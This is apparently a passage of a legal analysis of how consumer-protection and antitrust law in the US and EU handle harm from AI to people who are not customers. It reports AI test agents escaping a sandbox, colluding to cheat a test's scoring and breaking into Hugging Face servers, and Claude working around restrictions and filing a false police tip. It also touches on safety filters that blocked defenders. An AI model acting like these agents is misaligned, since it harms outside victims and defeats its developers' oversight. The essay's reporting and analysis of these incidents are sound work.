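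Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* examines the complaint, which also accused Rytr of unfairness. The FTC showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and its investigators had produced false ones themselves. It did not show that anyone had posted a fake review or that a shopper had relied on one. The commissioners approved the case three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, added that the majority had not weighed the tool's benefits, which might include helping honest customers write truthful reviews.

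Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review service. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. On the evidence in the complaint, the dissenters were probably right. In *Neovi* the FTC could point to cheques and emptied accounts. But it is very hard to trace a fake review to the tool that wrote it, so if the FTC insists on that kind of proof, it could wait years and never get it, even if the harm is real.

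### Would safety training count as deception?

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of deception law that could affect how AI companies protect outsiders. Under the proposal, companies might be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). President Trump had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners voted 2–0 for the proposal.

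*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, summarises the reasoning. AI companies have led consumers to expect the best output that current technology allows, and consumers rarely check what they get. A company may therefore deceive them if it secretly steers its system towards worse output to serve another objective. It can avoid this by clearly disclosing that objective. On this view, a state law that requires such steering would force companies to deceive consumers, and federal law would override it.

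Safety training, which among other things teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, looks a lot like steering. Suppose a user asks for help copying a neighbour's voice and the model declines. To protect the neighbour, the model gives the user a worse output than it could have produced. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a consumer away from her objective in the same formal sense as an undisclosed political aim does. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021.

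In a footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. A refusal to help with fraud would therefore be exempt. But a lot of dangerous information is lawful to publish, such as some research on how viruses spread, and a refusal to explain it might fall outside both exemptions. A company would then have to rely on disclosure, or on the FTC's concession that AI systems usually balance several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

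The proposal would probably not make ordinary safety training unlawful if companies are open about it. They would still face some risk, because the FTC wants disclosures to be prominent and admits that the line is hard to draw. Sayyed asks the agency to state outright that safety training, and refusals that follow a company's disclosed policies, do not violate Section 5, a clarification that would be useful and easy to make.

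The neighbour plays no part in the FTC's theory. Whether a refusal is deceptive depends on what the user expected, and the benefit to the neighbour does not count, because deception law has no step for weighing benefits. Sayyed writes that the exemptions may be sensible policy but cannot be derived from the law of deception. Under an unfairness theory, a company could at least argue that its refusals protect people. The proposal takes no position on unfairness, but Sayyed thinks any future unfairness theory would have to count safety and cybersecurity as benefits.

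The FTC's main example of the state laws it criticises was Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software is not the software's user, yet the FTC treated a rule meant to protect such people as a possible cause of deception towards users. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that complying with state law is not deceptive and that only Congress could override such laws. Sayyed makes a simpler objection, that a company can obey the state law and disclose that it is doing so.

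Other critics object on free-speech grounds. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a language model has no neutral starting point for a developer to depart from, because developers must choose how it behaves to make it a useful product. They ask readers to imagine the FTC applying the same policy to newspapers, and warn that a future commission could use it to police answers about vaccines or the climate.

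Most of the proposal's supporters wanted changes too. ICLE welcomed the call for a national framework, but pointed out that the major AI companies warn users about errors, so it is hard to show that they broke a promise. It also thought an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would be hard to win, since courts protect much false speech. The Cato Institute agreed that some state laws raise free-speech problems and urged the FTC to show restraint with its own powers. The FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026.

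### What could the FTC accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of?

The security incidents that the FTC is investigating fit the unfairness test better than Rytr's reviews did. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the models itself, and Hugging Face was an actual victim. Ferguson's objection to the Rytr case, that a tool is not unlawful just because someone might misuse it, would not help OpenAI, because no customer was misusing a product.

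The FTC could argue that testing a dangerous model without reasonable containment measures is unfair. It has made comparable arguments before. In its case over Rite Aid's face recognition, the FTC alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it. In a 2015 case about hackers who stole Wyndham hotel guests' payment details, a federal appeals court held that a company could be liable for poor security even though criminals committed the theft. The benefit weighed against the harm would be the time and money saved by weaker containment, rather than everything the finished model might do for its users.

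The FTC would still have to show a substantial injury to consumers. Because Hugging Face is a business, the case would depend heavily on what happened to the people who use it. If the damage was small and quickly repaired, the agency would need to rely on what such models were likely to do next, which would raise the dispute over the word "likely" again. The FTC would also have to explain a change of position, because in a 2023 blog post about generative AI it described concern about malicious use as going "well beyond FTC jurisdiction".

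A deception claim would be more conventional. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models in secure conditions, the FTC could sue over that statement without deciding whether Hugging Face is a consumer. A group of state attorneys general took a similar approach in October when they sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). California's separate suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to the bolder theory.

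The investigation was still widening in late October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency has not said publicly which theory it prefers, and it may not have decided.

Even a successful case might do little for past victims. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It used to recover money by going straight to federal court, which is how it made Neovi and Accusearch give up their revenue, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 because the provision the FTC relied on allows only injunctions. Today the most useful result for outsiders would probably be an order requiring better containment, which the FTC could enforce with fines.

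The government has also announced a duty that protects victims of AI incidents whether or not they are customers. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the Force said AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage.

### The European test

The European Union's main consumer-protection law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is tied more closely to buying. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer whom it reaches. Distortion means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice reads that phrase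 broadly, and held in 2013 that it includes deciding to enter a shop. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, without proof that they affect a decision, but most of these are sales tactics, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire.

People who lost money through Qchex had made no decision about Qchex or anything it sold, so the directive probably would not have helped them against Neovi, although laws on fraud and payments might have. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to pretend to sell something, the victim does make a transactional decision, and the fraudster has broken the directive's rules. But the company that supplied the cloned voice would usually be too far removed from that sale for the directive to apply.

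A 2024 amendment, which began to apply in September 2026, shows how the directive can benefit outsiders. The amendment bans vague environmental claims, such as calling a product "eco-friendly" without proof of excellent environmental performance. Pollution harms people who never see the product, but the EU addressed it by giving shoppers more reliable information. This will help a factory's neighbours only if enough shoppers care about those neighbours. A company that pollutes heavily but makes no environmental claims does not break the rule. The directive also leaves the health and safety of products to other laws.

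## How does competition law treat harm outside the market, even when AI companies agree to slow down?

Consumer-protection law often does little for people who are not customers, but it rarely stops a company from protecting them, whereas competition law can. If rival companies agree to hold back a product because it endangers people who don't use it, a court may find the agreement illegal even if the danger is real. American courts worked out most of the relevant rules decades ago, in cases about banks and engineers. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI services asked a federal court in California to apply those rules to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX.

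### Williamson's trade-off

In his 1968 article *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, Oliver Williamson modeled when a merger that raises prices could still be worth allowing because it lowers costs. Suppose the firms in a market sell 100 lamps a day at $10 each, which is also what a lamp costs to make. After they merge, the cost falls to $9.50, the price rises to $11 and sales drop to 90 a day.

The buyers lose $95. They pay an extra dollar for each of the 90 lamps they still buy, and lose a total of $5 of surplus on the 10 they no longer buy. The merged firm makes a profit of $135, so buyers and seller together are $40 better off despite the buyers' loss.

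Williamson's method gets the same $40 more simply. It subtracts the $5 deadweight loss from the $45 of cost savings (50 cents on each of 90 lamps) and leaves out the extra dollars buyers pay the firm, since the buyers' loss equals the firm's gain. Even a saving of six cents a lamp would have covered the deadweight loss. Williamson concluded that a small cut in costs can often make up for a fairly large rise in price, so a court that ignored cost savings might block mergers that make the economy more productive. He acknowledged that a government might also care about the distribution of income or about political power, but the basic calculation includes only buyers and sellers.

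Robert Bork adopted this calculation in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) and called the result "consumer welfare", using a broad definition of consumers. A year later, in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, the Supreme Court borrowed the phrase from Bork to describe the purpose of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Courts have mostly used it to mean the welfare of buyers. When a judgment refers to "welfare", the court therefore probably asked whether buyers paid more, although the word can suggest that it asked whether society gained.

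### One market at a time

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest commercial banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge. Together they would have had at least 30% of the area's commercial banking. They argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York's banks for very large loans and would bring business to the city.

The Supreme Court refused to weigh either benefit against the loss of competition in Philadelphia. It reasoned that if gains in one market could excuse harm in another, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. It also held that the banks could not save the merger by showing that it was beneficial on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

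The companies that wanted very large loans were at least bank customers. The rule can also work against people who take no part in any transaction. Antitrust law permits a merger that harms them without reducing competition. If a merger does reduce competition, its benefits to them cannot make it lawful.

The rule still has a sensible purpose. A court can roughly estimate what a merger will do to prices in one market. If it had to add up every consequence in every market, the merging firms could nearly always find a benefit somewhere, and the result would depend a lot on which consequences the judge found persuasive.

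Courts have not applied the rule consistently. In *Ohio v. American Express*, the Supreme Court treated cardholders and shops as part of a single market, so gains to cardholders could offset losses to shops. *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) concerned limits on what American colleges could give student athletes. The lower courts weighed the athletes' losses against possible benefits to sports fans, who are in a different market. The Supreme Court noted objections to this from outside commentators but did not decide the point because neither side had raised it. Both cases stretched the definition of the market, but everyone whose interests the courts weighed was buying from the defendants, selling to them or working for them.

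### Unsafe bridges

The Philadelphia decision was about mergers. The leading case on agreements between competitors to protect the public is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". This was largely an argument about harm to outsiders, since most of the people on a bridge when it collapses did not hire the engineer.

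The trial court rejected the argument without deciding whether price competition would make bridges less safe, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not need to decide this. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Court's description of the defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided competition is good for the country, so a court could ask whether a restraint helped or hurt competition, but not whether competition was bad in a particular trade. The Court pointed out that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people. It thought that exceptions for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act, and that anyone who wanted one should ask Congress.

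The engineers' rule was a weak safety measure. It made it harder for clients to compare fees, and it didn't require anyone to build stronger bridges. A government worried about bridges could license engineers or inspect their work. But the Court's reasoning would apply equally to a rule that saved many lives by restricting competition.

Companies have also used safety as a pretext. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. A fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes in its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

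Competition law sometimes protects people outside the market by stopping a slowdown. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of devices that reduce smog, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Those agreements slowed down technology that would have given everyone cleaner air. An agreement to slow down AI might instead protect people outside the market, but a court that refuses to consider them has no direct way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

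### Washing machines in Europe

EU law leaves more room for such arguments. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be necessary, and substantial competition must remain.

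The Commission applied this exception in 1999 to CECED, an association of appliance makers. The companies that made nearly all of Europe's washing machines had agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. This reduced choice and would probably raise prices, since inefficient machines tended to be cheap. The Commission found that a typical buyer would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It also estimated that the benefit to society from avoided pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In its view, these environmental benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if the individual buyers had gained nothing.

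That last point came close to a total-welfare standard, which counts everyone. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors are more cautious. They count "collective benefits", which reach people whether or not they value the product themselves, only if the beneficiaries include the consumers in the market or substantially overlap with them. The companies must show how much of the benefit goes to those consumers, and that share must make up for the consumers' losses.

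The guidelines give two examples. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of the benefit can count. Shoppers who pay more for cotton grown with less water and fewer chemicals probably live far from the fields, so the benefit to people near the fields probably cannot count.

Outsiders can also count indirectly, if consumers care about them. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority assessed a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised under better conditions. It counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that consumers would pay for it. It found that consumers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for the improvements to animal welfare and the environment, but that the improvements would cost them €1.46 a kilo, so it objected to the plan.

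Under the European test, an agreement among the voice-cloning firms in the invented market to require consent checks would probably fail, because subscribers would pay more while the benefit went to people who do not subscribe. An agreement that reduced the risk of a global catastrophe would have a better chance, because a catastrophe would harm subscribers too. Suppose a slowdown made an AI service worth $60 a year less to each subscriber. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, each subscriber would benefit overall if the slowdown cut their own risk of death that year by more than six in a million.

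The companies would still have to prove that reduction with objective and verifiable evidence, which would be extremely hard. Even so, the European test is, oddly, easier to meet when a danger threatens everyone than when it threatens only people outside the market.

### Nine hours in September

According to Felstead, Anthropic had said by June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, calling for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do.

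The essay set out three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks between competitors, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them.

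The other companies responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

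David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that they only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry.

Altman said two days later that OpenAI planned to act before any new law or antitrust exemption arrived. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That same week, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that an effort to change the law was already under way in the Senate.

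AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. The request was broad, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging," echoing FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's earlier warning about a regulatory moat against smaller rivals. Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity and questioned why they wanted more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

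A company could have an innocent reason for wanting both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, since Congress may take years to write the rules and an exemption would let companies act in the meantime. But a company that wanted to limit competition would ask for the same two things, so Ferguson's suspicion is understandable.

### Four subscribers go to court

The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, came on September 18, six days after the essay. The plaintiffs want to represent a class of consumers, and accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They claim that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times their losses).

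In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' posts as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

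The plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They would have little legal basis to object, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

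The case was apparently still at an early stage in early December 2026, with no reported ruling on whether it could go ahead.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty may be showing that there was an agreement at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs facts suggesting one, beyond similar behavior by competitors. "Dario is right" expresses agreement with an opinion but does not commit SpaceXAI to delay anything. Altman did make a promise, but it was about evaluators, who can work at a company without slowing it down. A day after the essay, Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

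Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes rivals actually working together. If that work involved testing models or preventing attacks, it may have been ordinary. If it included release dates or limits on training, the companies could be in serious legal trouble.

The subscribers would also have to show that they would have received better models sooner without the agreement. That is hard to prove, but antitrust law recognises this kind of loss. Since *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), anyone suing for damages under antitrust law has had to show an injury caused by reduced competition. A hospital attacked by an AI model has no such injury, even if the developer released the model early to beat a rival. The hospital therefore could not sue the companies under antitrust law for racing, but a subscriber might be able to sue them for agreeing to slow down.

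### Could the companies plead safety?

If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the court would have to decide how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which compares their benefits and harms to competition. But some agreements are illegal "per se", which means the court does not consider justifications. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause could easily look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

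The legal risk depends on the details of the pause. Felstead uses a proposal by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

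| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |

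A pause works better if companies make firm commitments, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats, but these measures also increase their legal risk because they would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would be an obstacle for the companies. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason does not distinguish AI very well, since unsafe bridges also endanger people who are not party to the contract. The possible scale of the harm is different, but the Court in 1978 did not say that a large enough danger would change its answer. In *Alston*, it again rejected an organisation's request for special treatment based on its social aims.

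A defendant can sometimes present a social benefit as a better product. In the 1990s the US government challenged an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to coordinate how much each family would pay. The trial court ruled against MIT. In 1993 an appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because the agreement might have improved the quality of education and given poorer students more choice. The parties then settled.

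AI companies could similarly argue that customers want safe models, and that one company's accident would make people distrust them all. That might justify joint testing or a common security standard. But the appeals court was concerned about students, who are the universities' customers. Under the AI companies' argument, the safety of outsiders would count only as far as AI customers care about it, as with the chickens' welfare in the Dutch case.

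A narrow agreement to share information about attacks would be much easier to defend than an agreement to limit progress, because it does not restrict what anyone can sell and might help each company improve its product. If AI companies are careful about what they discuss, they can probably do quite a lot of safety work together under existing law.

### Exemption, guidance or regulation

Companies might avoid even lawful cooperation if they are unsure where the limits are. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks this is already happening. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal policy. Felstead looks for ways to permit joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources while keeping the core principles of antitrust law. One approach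 is a safe harbour, a rule that protects conduct that meets stated conditions. Felstead wants protection for safety cooperation to be narrow and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

In the later article, Felstead asks the Justice Department and the FTC to issue guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into agreements between competitors, and AI safety came up in several submissions.

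In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports their answers without names. The most common view was that an exemption is unnecessary but guidance would help, such as letters in which the agencies tell companies whether they would object to a specific plan. One expert recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", as the steel pipe makers did. Another preferred regulating AI itself, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

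One panellist objected to the idea that existing law could sort good slowdowns from bad ones, because it would invite agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against safety. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and antitrust officials are not trained to do it. The panellist also feared that other social aims would soon be weighed in the same way, but still wanted guidance, and thought that an exemption from Congress might become outdated or reflect short-term politics.

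Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, but it does not bind private plaintiffs. A favorable letter from the Justice Department might have reassured the AI companies, but it would not have prevented *Buist*. Approval by officials does not make an agreement lawful either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies pointed out that the government had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that the government's knowledge gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

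Congress has created partial exceptions. Under a 1984 law, which it later extended, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government do not face treble damages. The law could protect a joint safety laboratory. But it does not generally cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so it would not cover a pause.

The Defense Production Act allows the president to authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, under government supervision, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is less clear whether the Act could cover an agreement to produce less of something.

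Constantin points out that companies in Europe cannot ask for a waiver. The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. The 2023 guidelines offer a safe harbour for sustainability standards, but a group of companies qualifies only if it has at most 20% of the market or the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading AI companies probably have more than 20% of the market between them, and a deliberate slowdown would have trouble meeting the condition on price and quality.

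Some critics oppose an exemption because they do not trust the companies that want it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A simultaneous slowdown may make it easier for the leading company to keep its lead.

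Amodei had answered a similar accusation in August, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because the members of a cartel also restrict themselves. A limit that costs each company some sales can still raise their profits if it spares them an expensive race. But a slowdown could still protect the public even if companies support it for selfish reasons. The practical question is whether someone other than the companies sets the terms and checks that the agreement stays limited to safety.

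### One company's delay and an industry's agreement

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay did not depend on its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which is that it wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

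Section 1 applies to agreements between companies, not to a decision that one company makes by itself. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on the same six-week delay, a court might have found it illegal without hearing their reasons. Anthropic's subscribers would have waited just as long either way, and strangers would probably have been safer if both companies had waited.

Even one company's announcement can create antitrust risk if it invites a rival to do the same. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to offer its only competitor a truce in a price war, and Valassis settled. An AI company would take a similar risk by announcing that it would delay its next model if a named rival did too.

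Anthropic did not attach such a condition to its delay. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits, who care about safety. If they copy Anthropic for that reason, they are competing on safety, which antitrust law encourages. But Felstead notes that Anthropic has said a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in the lead.

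Limits that applied to every leading company would avoid that problem. Suppose one company proposed that they all agree to a limit on their models' capabilities, which none would exceed until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

Publicly proposing such limits is probably lawful. But if the companies adopted them by private agreement, they would be agreeing on how good their products could be, and a precise measure would make the agreement easier to enforce and to prove in court. They would have a hard time defending it under current American law, no matter how many people it protected.

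In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Congress could also consider everyone a slowdown would protect, including people who have never used AI, without having to show that it would benefit competition.

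## What can someone do who is attacked with, or by, an AI system they never used?

Until Congress passes such a statute, outsiders harmed by AI must rely mostly on older law, and their chances depend on who was running the system. Often it is a customer of the AI company, such as a fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner. The pensioner can then blame the fraudster, though the police may never find him. But a developer can also run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for its own research, and those agents can attack an outsider without being told to, in which case the victim can blame only the developer.

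### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

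Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. These totals are approximate because there was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

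The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and advise its users to change their access tokens. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the agents took 17,000 actions over four and a half days. California's attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days, perhaps because he leaves out earlier probing.

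Fortune reported that OpenAI did not initially know its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and linked the two the next day.

Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions by Claude on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet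 access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Safeguards for strangers

OpenAI's customers had little reason to object to its testing, because the attack did not affect their data or interrupt the products they paid for. A regulator who looked only at their welfare would have found nothing wrong. When customers themselves use AI dangerously, a safeguard protects strangers by slowing the customers down or blocking their requests.

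Companies do have some reason to restrain a model, since their customers don't want an assistant that breaks into a supplier's network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in later tests, ChatGPT's standard setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had built those protections for a product and did not use them in the July tests, where no customer would have been harmed without them.

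Safeguards can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the work because a defender submitting an attacker's commands looks much like an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Delangue has since argued that open models make the world safer. His company makes its money from hosting them, but this case does support his argument.

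AI tools can also protect people who never use them. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

However, word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. On that evidence, the audits did far more good than harm. If AI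 companies had to pay for every attack that a security tool made easier, they might stop offering such tools, because they would earn nothing from the safety of other people's websites.

### Bystanders and defective products

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car went out of control, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming car. California already allowed buyers to sue the maker of a defective product without proving that it had been careless, a rule known as strict liability. The state's Supreme Court extended the rule to the people in the other car. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, need more protection than buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a maker with a good reputation.

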